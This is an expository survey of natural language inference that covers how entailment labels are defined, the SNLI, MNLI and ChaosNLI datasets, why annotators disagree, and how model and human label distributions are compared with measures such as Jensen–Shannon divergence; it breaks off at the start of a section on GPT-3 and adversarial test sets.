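# How large language models judge textual entailment, and how their labels compare with people's

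## The three-way task and how answers are compared

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one short text, the hypothesis, is true if another, the premise, is taken as given. The three possible answers are entailment (the hypothesis is true), contradiction (it is false) and neutral (it may or may not be true). An older name for the task is recognising textual entailment.

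When Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, hired workers to write such pairs, they explained the labels with a single premise, "Two dogs are running through a field," and one hypothesis for each label:

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The dogs could be puppies and there could be a stick, but the premise settles neither point.
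- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." Nothing can run and sit at once.

Programs that search documents or answer questions constantly need this kind of judgement. In an example from *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018), a program has to recognise that "John bought a novel yesterday" answers the question "Did John buy a book?" For some years NLI was also a standard test for language models, but *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that hardly any developers of large models still reported a score on it. Part of the interest has moved to pairs on which people disagree, because researchers can use them to test whether a model's answers are spread across the labels the way people's are.

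### What a reader would infer

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis when the premise cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish two kinds of entailment. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" because of its form, whatever the adjectives mean. The entailment from "Tom is thin" to "Tom is not overweight" depends on what "thin" and "overweight" mean.

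NLI uses a looser standard than either. Under the usual definition, which NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011) repeats, a text T entails a hypothesis H when a typical human reader "would infer that H is most likely true". The reader may draw on ordinary background knowledge.

Korman and colleagues use small examples to show why the strict notion of entailment is inadequate. Anyone who reads that there are Algerians in Paris will infer that there are Algerians in France, though Paris could logically belong to another country. Anyone who reads that most of the passengers in a crash survived will infer that some died. Strictly, the premise would still be true if everyone had survived, but a writer who knew that would have written "all". The strict notion also includes too much. A self-contradictory premise strictly implies every sentence, and a set of axioms strictly implies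 theorems that no ordinary reader could derive from them.

Korman and colleagues do not accept the usual definition as it stands, though. If John enters a raffle with a million tickets, a reader would infer that he most probably lost, so the usual definition makes "John lost the raffle" an entailment. They think this is plainly wrong, since somebody wins and it may be John. Their own definition leaves out "most likely" and asks whether a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis outright. Researchers face the same choice of wording when they write instructions for people and models.

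Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the informal standard "entailment by democracy" and object that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning, so a model could earn a high score by copying them. This objection seems right if NLI is treated as a test of logic. It has less force when the aim is to find out how people read, because then the human judgements are what is being studied and no higher authority can overrule them. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) raises a different worry, that the task leaves out context and the speaker's purpose. For example, "Either it's alive or it's not" is logically empty, but people use it to get something across.

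### Where the pairs came from

Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised the first shared competition in 2005 for PASCAL, a European research network. Their account opens PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). The competition used 1,367 pairs, mostly in the style of news, and allowed only two answers, true and false. An inference that was very probable but not certain still counted as true. Two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of the examples, and the organisers discarded the rest. One organiser then removed a further 13% that looked controversial. In total, they removed a third of the material before any program was tested, because they explicitly wanted a set of judgements that nobody would dispute.

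The third answer came a few years later. Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues write in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that the previous competition introduced it, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou date that competition to 2008.

A little over a thousand pairs is enough to test a program but far too few to train a neural network. Bowman and colleagues therefore built the Stanford NLI corpus, SNLI, with 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk were shown photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one "definitely" true of the photo, one that "might be" true, and one "definitely" false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people each chose a label, making five with the writer's own. A label chosen by at least three of the five became the gold label, which later researchers treat as the right answer.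 All five people agreed on 58% of these pairs. In about 2%, no label had three votes, so Bowman and colleagues marked those pairs with a dash and left them out of their experiments.

Photo captions describe visible scenes, with little about time, belief or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure on ten kinds of English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. For each line of text, a worker wrote one sentence that was "definitely correct" about the situation, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect". The share of unanimous pairs was 58.2%, almost the same as in SNLI, despite the harder texts.

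### The trouble with neutral

People agree least on the neutral label. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They found 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. *GeoHard* (2024) reports the same ordering with a different measure, the average entropy of the labels (higher means more disagreement). In MNLI it is 0.47 for neutral pairs, 0.32 for entailment and 0.27 for contradiction. Models also make most of their errors on neutral pairs, at least on the mathematical sentences in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025).

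One cause is the wording of the instructions. In *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) point out that some datasets describe neutral to their annotators as "might be correct" and others as "neither". A hypothesis about tax law, set against a premise about two dogs, fits "neither", while "might be correct" suggests that the hypothesis should be plausible. They also argue that the label covers two states of mind: a true neutral, in which the annotator finds no strong reason for entailment or for contradiction, and a conflicting neutral, in which the annotator finds strong reasons for both. Their evidence is that all the small classifiers they trained did better with neutral split into high-agreement and low-agreement pairs than with a single extra class for every disputed pair. This evidence is indirect because no annotator in these datasets gave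 a reason for choosing neutral, so Nighojkar and colleagues had to infer the state of mind from the spread of labels.

Another cause is doubt about what the two texts refer to. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The second contradicts the first if both describe the same boat, but the pair is neutral if there may be two boats. Assuming that both sentences always describe the same event does not help much, because a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would then contradict one about what the writer ate for lunch. SNLI avoids most of this problem by tying both sentences to one photograph, but it remains elsewhere. Among 1,143 pairs of a claim and a piece of evidence, *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) counts 905 as neutral and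 another 135 as ambiguous, meaning that no label is correct until someone decides whether the two texts share a subject.

As in the raffle example, annotators can differ on how certain a hypothesis must be to count as entailed. One MNLI premise reads "I am a lacto-vegetarian", and its hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The gold label is neutral, but one annotator chose entailment. A lacto-vegetarian does eat dairy, and love of cheese is a plausible reason, but the premise doesn't give one.

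### Putting the question to a model

The simplest way to ask a chat model is to use the label names without explaining them. The prompt in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) tells the model to decide whether two sentences "exhibit entailment, neutral, or contradiction", in some versions after three solved examples. This relies on the model having learned the technical meanings of these words in training. Other researchers use everyday language and ask whether the hypothesis is true, false or neither, or, as in *GeoHard*, put "Does this imply" between the two texts and list the labels as options. A third approach is to give the model the human annotators' instructions, which allows the fairest comparison with people because everyone then answers the same question.

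Many prompts fall somewhere in between and define the labels in a line each. The one in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) is typical. With its wording slightly shortened, its labels reordered and a pair filled in, it runs:

```
Judge the relationship between a premise and a hypothesis.
Choose one of three labels:

- Entailment: The hypothesis is most likely true given the premise.
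- Neutral: The premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis.
- Contradiction: The hypothesis is most likely false given the premise.

Answer with one word only, the label.

Premise: Two dogs are running through a field.
Hypothesis: Some puppies are running to catch a stick.
```

Some prompts use more than three labels. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) splits entailment into what the premise states and what it only implies, so the model chooses among four.

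The definitions differ in ways that are easy to miss unless they are read side by side. The table adds the wording that Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) used to collect 100 labels for each pair in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. It also adds the truth-value definitions from *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), whose annotators also checked whether one could assert the premise and deny the hypothesis together.

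| Source of the wording | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | definitely true | might be true | definitely false |
| MNLI | definitely correct | might be correct | definitely incorrect |
| Nie and colleagues | definitely correct | neither | definitely incorrect |
| *Not another Negation Benchmark* | must be true | can be true or false | must be false |
| The 2026 chat prompt above | most likely true | neither entailed nor contradicted | most likely false |

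The hypothesis that John lost the raffle is an entailment under the 2026 prompt's wording, "most likely true", but neutral under the MNLI instructions' wording, "definitely correct". A model that follows the prompt faithfully will therefore disagree with a crowd that followed the MNLI instructions faithfully, and an experimenter who scores the model against the crowd will record an error. It is hard to say how often this happens with real pairs, but it is most likely with pairs that divide people.

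### From one answer to a distribution

A hundred people give a hundred labels. Their shares, for instance 66% entailment, 32% neutral and 2% contradiction, form the human label distribution. A model normally returns one label, so researchers need some way to get shares out of it. There are four in common use:

- Repeated sampling: put the same pair to the model many times, with some randomness switched on, and count the labels.
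- First-token probabilities: offer the labels as options A, B and C, and read off how probable the model makes each letter as the first piece of its answer.
- Asking for percentages: have the model estimate directly what share of people would choose each label.
- Pooling: put the pair to several models and count each model's label as a vote.

These need not agree with one another, even for the same model and pair. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, tried asking for the distribution directly, found it difficult in early tests, and turned to first-token probabilities. They instructed the model to start its answer with a single letter and took the raw scores $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_C$ that it computes for the three letters. They then converted the scores into shares, in one version with the formula

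$$p_j=\frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\exp(s_A/\tau)+\exp(s_B/\tau)+\exp(s_C/\tau)}$$

Models tend to favour whichever option comes first, so they ran all six orderings of the labels and averaged the results.

The temperature $\tau$ calls for caution because the experimenter chooses it, and it changes how unsure the same model looks. If the raw scores are 30, 20 and 10, $\tau=1$ gives the first letter more than 99.99% of the probability, while $\tau=20$, the default of Chen and colleagues, gives the three letters about 51%, 31% and 19%.

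### Measuring the gap

Write $p$ for the human label distribution of a pair, $q$ for the model's, and $c$ for a label. The oldest score ignores distributions altogether. Accuracy is the share of the $N$ pairs on which the model's label $\hat{y}_i$ is the majority label:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i=\arg\max_c\,p_i(c)\right]$$

Entropy measures how much the people disagree, with no model involved:

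$$H(p)=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

The entropy of the labels is zero when everyone picks the same one. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits and reaches its maximum of 1.58 when the three labels are equally popular.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) builds on it by comparing each of them with their average, $m=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

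$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Some papers also report the total variation distance, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c|p(c)-q(c)|$, which is the share of votes that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Madaan and colleagues discuss a pair from MNLI. The premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's." The hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best." Of 100 people, 66 chose entailment, 32 neutral and 2 contradiction. They may have split because "better" need not mean more enjoyable, and "the best" may suggest more than two campaigns. To compare their answers with those of a model that answers "entailment" every time, let $p=(0.66,\,0.32,\,0.02)$ for the people and $q=(1,\,0,\,0)$ for the model.

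The model's answer counts as correct because entailment is the majority label, though it would count as wrong against the original MNLI label, which was neutral. The entropy of the human labels is $0.396+0.526+0.113\approx1.03$ bits, about two thirds of the maximum. The total variation distance between the model's answer and the human labels is 0.34, the share of people who did not choose entailment.

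KL divergence is infinite here because the model gives neutral a probability of zero while 32 people chose it, so the formula divides by zero. In practice, researchers replace the zeros with a tiny number, and the result depends on which number they choose. That is presumably why Chen and colleagues could report a KL divergence of 9.288 between MNLI's single labels and the 100-person distributions, compared with 0.364 for a guess of one third for each label.

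JSD avoids the problem because the average $m=(0.83,\,0.16,\,0.01)$ has no zeros where the people or the model have votes. In base 2:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=0.66\log_2\frac{0.66}{0.83}+0.32\log_2 2+0.02\log_2 2\approx0.122$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)=\log_2\frac{1}{0.83}\approx0.269$$

The average of the two is 0.195, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its square root, 0.44, is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Papers use "JSD" for both quantities. Nie and colleagues define JSD as the distance, and Chen and colleagues and *Distributed NLI* (2021) also use it that way. Madaan and colleagues call their JSD a divergence but compare their results with a human figure from Nie and colleagues, which is a distance.

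These measures also depend on the base of the logarithm, which papers often leave out but readers can sometimes work out. A guess of one third for each label has a KL divergence from the human labels of $\log 3$ minus their entropy. For the SNLI part of their data, Nie and colleagues report an average KL of 0.5457 for this guess and an average entropy of 0.80. In natural logarithms, the entropy would be $1.0986-0.5457=0.553$, which equals 0.80 bits. So the entropies are in bits and the KL figures are in natural units. The JSD figure for the same guess also fits natural logarithms, which would limit the Jensen-Shannon distance to 0.83, although the paper gives its range as 0 to 1.

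For the Liddy pair and the model that always answers "entailment", these choices produce four different numbers:

| | Base 2 | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.195 | 0.135 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance (square root) | 0.44 | 0.37 |

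## One hundred human labels for each pair

All of these measures compare a model with a distribution of human labels, and the five labels per pair in SNLI and MNLI are too few to estimate that distribution well. With five labels, each share must be a multiple of 20%, and one changed vote can flip the majority. Two projects therefore collected labels from far more people. The first examined whether people disagree for reasons other than carelessness. The second produced ChaosNLI, a dataset used in many later comparisons between models and people.

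### Ratings on a sliding scale

Suppose 66 of 100 people call a pair entailment and 32 call it neutral. Perhaps everyone thinks the hypothesis is fairly likely, and they differ only on whether that is enough for entailment. Or perhaps there are two camps, one sure that the hypothesis follows and the other seeing no support for it. The three-way labels would be the same in both cases, but ratings on a graded scale would have one peak in the first case and two in the second.

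In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 short pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and asked 50 Mechanical Turk workers to rate each pair with a sliding bar. Workers moved the bar towards one end if the hypothesis was definitely true given the premise, towards the other if it was definitely false, and left it near the middle if the premise did not establish either. Some people use the whole bar and others barely leave the centre, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski rescaled each worker's ratings to the same average and spread. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings, they had 496 pairs, averaging 39 ratings each.

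If disagreement is only noise around one true answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve, wide for hard pairs and narrow for easy ones. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held out ten ratings per pair. They fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several to the remaining ratings, then checked which gave the held-out ratings the higher probability. An extra curve that only fitted chance patterns in the remaining ratings would predict the held-out ones badly.

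One curve was enough for most pairs. For about 20%, the mixture had a second peak with more than a fifth of the weight, and when the mixture and the single curve differed, the mixture usually predicted the unseen ratings better. More than two sizeable peaks were rare. The label for one of the two-peaked pairs depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful, and the label for another depended on whether "confess that" guarantees that the confession is true.

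Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when given more context, even though readers of isolated sentences have to imagine a setting and may imagine different ones. They took sentences from Wikipedia and made each hypothesis by swapping one word for a related word. Raters saw just the two words, the two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by the hypothesis. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. People shown only "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that the one may or may not involve the other. Given a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, they split into a larger group near contradiction and a smaller one near neutral.

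Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part exploratory, because long texts are tiring and tired raters vary more. But tiredness should widen a single peak rather than create a second one, so the better evidence is how much the extra peaks improved the prediction of unseen ratings. That improvement roughly doubled from words to sentences (0.11 to 0.21) and was nearly the same for paragraphs (0.22). On this measure, extending the context from a sentence to a paragraph did not reduce the disagreement or clearly increase it.

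They also tested whether the probabilities a trained classifier gives to the labels already capture the disagreement. They fine-tuned BERT, a standard language model of the time, on each dataset and looked only at pairs where its top label matched both the old and the new majority. Its probabilities still differed from the human ratings by far more than chance variation could explain. How BERT spread its probability across the labels depended mostly on the dataset. It nearly always split the probability on one collection of news pairs and typically put it all on one label in SNLI.

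### How ChaosNLI came about

For ChaosNLI, described in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal went back to the three ordinary labels so that they could compare new labels directly with old ones. They collected 464,500 new labels, 100 for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs, 1,599 MNLI pairs and 1,532 items from αNLI, where the reader sees the beginning and end of a tiny story and picks the likelier of two middles. In one story, Uncle Jock can't believe he is rich, and after a year of good living he is poor again. Of 100 people, 48 chose the middle in which he spent the money on extravagant things, and 52 chose the one in which he managed it badly. Because αNLI is a different task, only the 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI bear on entailment.

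Nie and colleagues deliberately chose only pairs on which exactly three of the original five labels agreed, explaining in a footnote that they wanted to bring out disagreement. These pairs make up about 15% of each development set (the roughly 10,000 pairs that researchers use to check a model while building it). In a pilot, they also collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs whose original five labels were unanimous. The new labels had an average entropy of 0.31 bits, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI.

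Because ChaosNLI consists of disputed pairs, a model will usually score much lower on it than on NLI in general, and people disagree much more about its pairs than they would about ordinary ones. A ChaosNLI figure quoted without this context can mislead.

Quality control was difficult because nobody can tell a careless worker from a sincere dissenter on a disputed pair. Nie and colleagues therefore tested workers on a separate set of easy pairs, on each of which more than 95% of 50 people had given the same label. Workers had to label five of these correctly before they could start, and two in five workers failed. After that, about one pair in ten was a hidden easy one, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75%. This should have excluded people who clicked at random, but it may also have excluded a few sincere people with unusual readings, so the 100 labels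 represent a screened group and not the general public. Workers were also quick, with a median time of 10 seconds per SNLI pair and 13 per MNLI pair.

### New majorities and old labels

The label that most of the 100 people chose differed from the original label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 20% for SNLI, but the count in its table gives 25%.) The pairs whose label changed make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MNLI one, assuming that no pair outside the selection would have changed.

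Some of the reversals were lopsided. One SNLI premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five labels were entailment, but 93 of the new 100 were neutral, since she might be listening to a podcast or to nothing.

The way SNLI was built helps explain such accidents. One of the five labels came from the worker who wrote the hypothesis, presumably intending it to be true, so only two of the other four people had to agree for a majority. If 7% of people would choose entailment, as the new labels suggest, at least two out of four will do so about once in 37 tries, which is often across thousands of pairs.

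Chance does not fully explain the changes, because they followed a pattern within each dataset. Among the MNLI pairs, neutral majorities fell from 721 to 583 and entailment majorities rose from 513 to 741. Among the SNLI pairs, neutral majorities rose from 677 to 813 and entailment majorities fell. Nie and colleagues guess that MNLI's mix of genres contributed to the difference. Their new wording for neutral, "neither", can hardly be the whole reason, since workers saw it for both datasets and the labels moved in opposite directions.

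### A second hundred people

To estimate how close a model should come to the human label distribution, Nie and colleagues asked 100 new people to label 200 of the pairs from each dataset. The Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between the two panels' label distributions averaged 0.061 for SNLI and 0.070 for MNLI.

Those numbers are about as small as they could be. Two panels drawn from exactly the same population will still differ a little by luck. For panels of $n$ people choosing among $k$ labels, the Jensen–Shannon divergence in natural logarithms is then approximately

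$$\mathrm{JSD}\approx\frac{\chi^2_{k-1}}{4n}$$

where $\chi^2_{k-1}$ is a chi-square variable with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With 100 people per panel, the average square root works out at 0.063 for three labels and 0.040 for two. The two-label αNLI items came out at 0.042. So nearly all of the difference between the panels looks like luck of the draw, and a different screened crowd from the same website would disagree in the same proportions. This is strong evidence against the idea that the disagreement is random noise, though it doesn't rule out errors that many people share.

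The majority label is less stable than the distribution. The second panel's majority matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI pairs but only 86% of the MNLI pairs, presumably because many MNLI pairs are close to a tie. A model that also matches the first panel's majority on 86% of the MNLI pairs may therefore have no room to improve.

Nie and colleagues ran nine classifiers, all trained on more than 900,000 pairs from SNLI and MNLI, and compared each classifier's probabilities for the three labels with the shares of people who chose them. The table shows three of the classifiers. Accuracy is measured against the new majority label, and the human row uses the smaller sample.

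| | SNLI distance | SNLI accuracy | MNLI distance | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second panel of 100 people | 0.061 | 94% | 0.070 | 86% |
| One third for each label | 0.383 | – | 0.302 | – |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.221 | 79% | 0.311 | 64% |
| BERT-base | 0.235 | 73% | 0.306 | 56% |
| DistilBERT | 0.244 | 70% | 0.313 | 51% |

On the MNLI pairs, none of the nine classifiers came closer to the human shares than a guess of one third for each label. A uniform guess is never badly wrong, while a classifier trained on one "correct" label per pair tends to be confident, which scores badly when people are split. People also disagreed more on the MNLI pairs, which favors the uniform guess.

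More accurate models did not necessarily match the human label shares more closely. RoBERTa-large was the most accurate of the nine models on both datasets, but on MNLI the much less accurate BERT-base came closest to the human shares. When Nie and colleagues sorted the pairs by the entropy of their human labels, accuracy fell from about 90% where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least. They concluded that most of the remaining errors on these benchmarks were on pairs that people dispute, and doubted that competing to reduce those errors was worthwhile. Madaan and colleagues later found that, of the Llama 3.1 models, only the largest scored consistently higher against the 100-person majority than against the old labels.

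### Why people disagree

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined 450 of ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs, plus 60 with no majority among the original five labels, for possible reasons the annotators disagreed. They identified ten, in three groups: doubt about what the sentences mean, gaps in the instructions, and habits of the annotators. Six of their pairs appear here, some with the premise shortened.

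| Cause | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How probable is enough | It's absurd. Sir James nodded again. | Sir James thinks it's absurd. | 63 | 35 | 2 |
| Meaning of a word | Technological advances generally come in waves. | Advances in electronics come in waves. | 82 | 17 | 1 |
| Reference | Jahangir's wife, Nur Jahan, built this for her father, a Mughal Prime Minister. | Nur Jahan's husband Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister. | 24 | 45 | 31 |
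| Time | The park received Corbett's name after India became independent. | The park used to be named after Corbett. | 36 | 34 | 30 |
| Question as hypothesis | Where is art? | What is the place of virtue? | 1 | 59 | 40 |
| Small addition | 58 percent of Columbia/HCA's beds lie empty. | 58% of Columbia/HCA's beds are empty, said the report. | 97 | 3 | 0 |

Probability was the most common cause. In the larger of two rounds of annotation, it was the only cause for 29% of the pairs that had one. A nod usually means agreement, so Sir James probably finds the thing absurd, but that isn't stated in the premise. This is the same problem as in the raffle example, and the instruction "definitely correct" evidently did not settle it for everyone.

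The meaning of a word came second, at 17%. In one MNLI pair, a speaker complains that a place isn't large enough, though about forty thousand people squeezed in, and the hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of the original five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. They may have read "many" differently, since forty thousand is a lot of people but perhaps not for a stadium.

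Reference accounted for another 12%. If there was only one prime minister, the hypothesis about Nur Jahan's husband contradicts the premise. If her father and her husband both held the office at different times, the pair is neutral. The 24 votes for entailment are harder to defend, and Jiang and de Marneffe suspect that these people skimmed over the difference. The label for the park pair depends on when the reader imagines the hypothesis being said, and on whether "used to be" implies that the name has since changed.

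The question pair is a defect in the data. A question is neither true nor false, so people can't sensibly judge whether "What is the place of virtue?" is definitely correct. They answered anyway, and Jiang and de Marneffe think these annotators relied on surface features, such as how many unrelated words had been swapped in.

A possible cause of disagreement does not always make people disagree. One hypothesis added the words "said the report", which the premise does not support, yet 97 of 100 people labelled the pair as entailment. Only 7 did so when another hypothesis added "all year round" to a sentence about hiring windsurfing equipment. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people overlook additions that are beside the main point.

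They inferred all this from the sentences and the votes, without any reasons from the annotators. That leaves room for guesswork, which later datasets such as VariErr reduce by asking annotators to explain their labels.

### The small part that formal structure plays

The biggest causes on that list have little to do with logic in the narrow sense. But words like "not", "every" and "few" are notoriously tricky, so one might expect pairs that contain them to divide people more. Choi (2026) measured this effect in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*

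The measurement relies on a property called monotonicity. "Some dogs bark" stays true if "dogs" is replaced with the more general "animals", so that position is upward monotone. "No dogs bark" implies that no puppies bark, but not that no animals bark, so its position is downward monotone. "Most dogs bark" implies neither that most animals bark nor that most puppies bark. A reader who only checks whether the hypothesis describes the same scene in vaguer words will usually be right in the first case but can easily be wrong in the others. If some readers follow the logic and some don't, their labels should split.

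Choi wrote a program that marks such words and ran it on all 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. It found 2,558 purely upward hypotheses and 555 others. People disagreed more about the others. A random hypothesis from the smaller group has higher entropy than a random one from the larger group about 64% of the time, ignoring ties.

Part of this effect comes from mixing two datasets, because SNLI has few tricky words and less disagreement. Among the MNLI pairs alone, the gap between upward and downward hypotheses was less than half as large. Choi also checked 300 of the program's decisions by hand and estimated that about one in nine hypotheses marked as not upward contained no word that should have triggered the mark. In the worst case, errors at that rate could make the effect negligible. Choi therefore describes the effect as a small association of uncertain size.

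Formal features of the sentences only weakly predict how much people disagree about a single pair. Monotonicity accounts for 3% to 4% of the variation in entropy between pairs. A classifier that used 20 formal features of both sentences to identify the more disputed half of the pairs reached an AUC of 0.606, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one of Choi's examples, the premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful." The program finds no tricky word in the hypothesis, yet people split 25, 49 and 26 across the three labels, close to the maximum possible disagreement. Another hypothesis contains the word "nothing", but 80 of 100 people chose the same label for it.

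The kind of disagreement did not change either. On 498 pairs with annotators' explanations, the shares of outright errors and of reasons that appealed to logical conflict were about the same in both groups.

This low ceiling has two qualifications. ChaosNLI contains only pairs that had already divided people, so formal structure might explain more (or less) of the difference between a disputed pair and a clear one. Also, a program that searches for listed words does not work out how they combine. Choi leaves open whether a better program would find more, but it would have to find much more to change the conclusion.

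### Is the crowd the right standard?

People were arguing about the worth of such labels long before anyone collected 100 for each pair. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, critics of the first textual entailment competition wanted a definition that specified which kinds of inference count and how much world knowledge a reader may use. In 2006 Christopher Manning, later one of the creators of SNLI, answered that the standard should be whatever an ordinary careful person would be "happy to infer". The big datasets, which gave untrained workers short instructions, followed Manning's standard.

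Some researchers still argue that human votes should not settle whether an inference is correct. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) proposes collecting explanations for NLI pairs from LangPro, an automatic theorem prover that works on ordinary sentences. Experts would review pairs where the prover and the crowd disagree, and the prover's label could replace the crowd's. The paper's example is modus tollens, which infers "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". People are known to be bad at it, but that is no reason to drop it from the task. Arkoudas and Batzoglou, who criticize "entailment by democracy", argue that a vote gives no basis for calling any inference correct or incorrect.

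The strongest argument on this side is that people can repeat the same mistake, so getting the same labels again doesn't show that they are correct. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed that disagreement carries over to new ratings, and the second ChaosNLI panel reproduced the first panel's results almost perfectly. But about 97 people would presumably accept "said the report" again, and as Jiang and de Marneffe point out, a program that checks summaries against such labels could approve a summary that invents a source. If a new panel answered the question about virtue, around 40 people would probably choose contradiction again, and their answers would mean no more than the first 40 did.

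Defenders of the crowd can answer that shared logical mistakes account for a small part of the data. If they caused most of the disagreement, disputed pairs should contain many negations and quantifiers, but Choi found that these explain almost none of it. The frequent causes are doubts about probability, word meaning and reference. A theorem prover can't settle those, because someone has to choose a reading before it can prove anything. Logic can show that the Nur Jahan pair is a contradiction if there was one prime minister and neutral if there were two, but not which of these a reader should assume. *Distributed NLI* argues that when people don't agree, the question of which one answer a human would give is badly defined, and that a model can avoid the problem by predicting the spread of answers, without stricter instructions for annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want models to pass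 this uncertainty on, so that a later program can decide what to do with a disputed inference.

The defenders seem to be right about most of ChaosNLI, but the critics are right about pairs like the one on virtue. A model's average distance from the human label shares combines both kinds of pair, so a model that learned to imitate the crowd on the second kind would get a better score.

Both camps also face a difficulty. Jiang and de Marneffe observe that the shares mean different things for different pairs. For Sir James and his nod, 63% entailment can be read as one reader's belief that he probably finds the matter absurd. For Nur Jahan, some readers assume one prime minister and others assume two, and each may be quite sure, so the 31% for contradiction needn't reflect any one reader's degree of belief. A model that gave 24%, 45% and 31% as its own probabilities there would match the distribution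 of labels but not any individual reader's judgment. The sliding scale could separate these cases, but Nie and colleagues collected only labels.

Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024), in *More Labels or Cases?*, go further and conclude that neither the majority vote nor the vote shares reliably represent a pair's label. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest dropping the exact shares and listing every label that at least 20 of 100 people chose. The Sir James pair would get entailment and neutral, and the Nur Jahan pair would get all three. Such a list is easier to act on than percentages, for example in automatic fact-checking, where someone has to decide whether to accept a claim, but it loses the difference between 63 votes and 35.

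## Llama 3.1 and what counts as a wrong answer

Researchers first tested large language models on NLI by comparing each answer with one correct label, without accounting for disagreement between people. The early models did badly by that standard.

### GPT-3 and the adversarial sets

By 2019, fine-tuned classifiers scored so well on MNLI that researchers built harder tests. One of them, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs made from templates with a very simple vocabulary. A reader who assumes that a hypothesis follows whenever its words appear in the premise will get many of these pairs wrong. For example, "The judge near the lawyers laughed" contains the words "the lawyers laughed" but does not entail that they did. HANS has only two answers, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%.

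*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset written by people trying to make models fail. A writer saw a short passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. When the model chose a different label, other people checked the writer's. Writers worked against BERT in the first round and against stronger RoBERTa models in the next two. Over all three rounds, the model appeared to be wrong on 18.5% of attempts, but the checkers confirmed the writer's label for only about half of those, even though each writer had set out to give the pair a definite label.

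The ANLI test sets contain only pairs that the opposing model got wrong. As *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) points out, the BERT model from the first round therefore scores zero on that round. GPT-3 was not used to select the pairs, so its score is easier to interpret.

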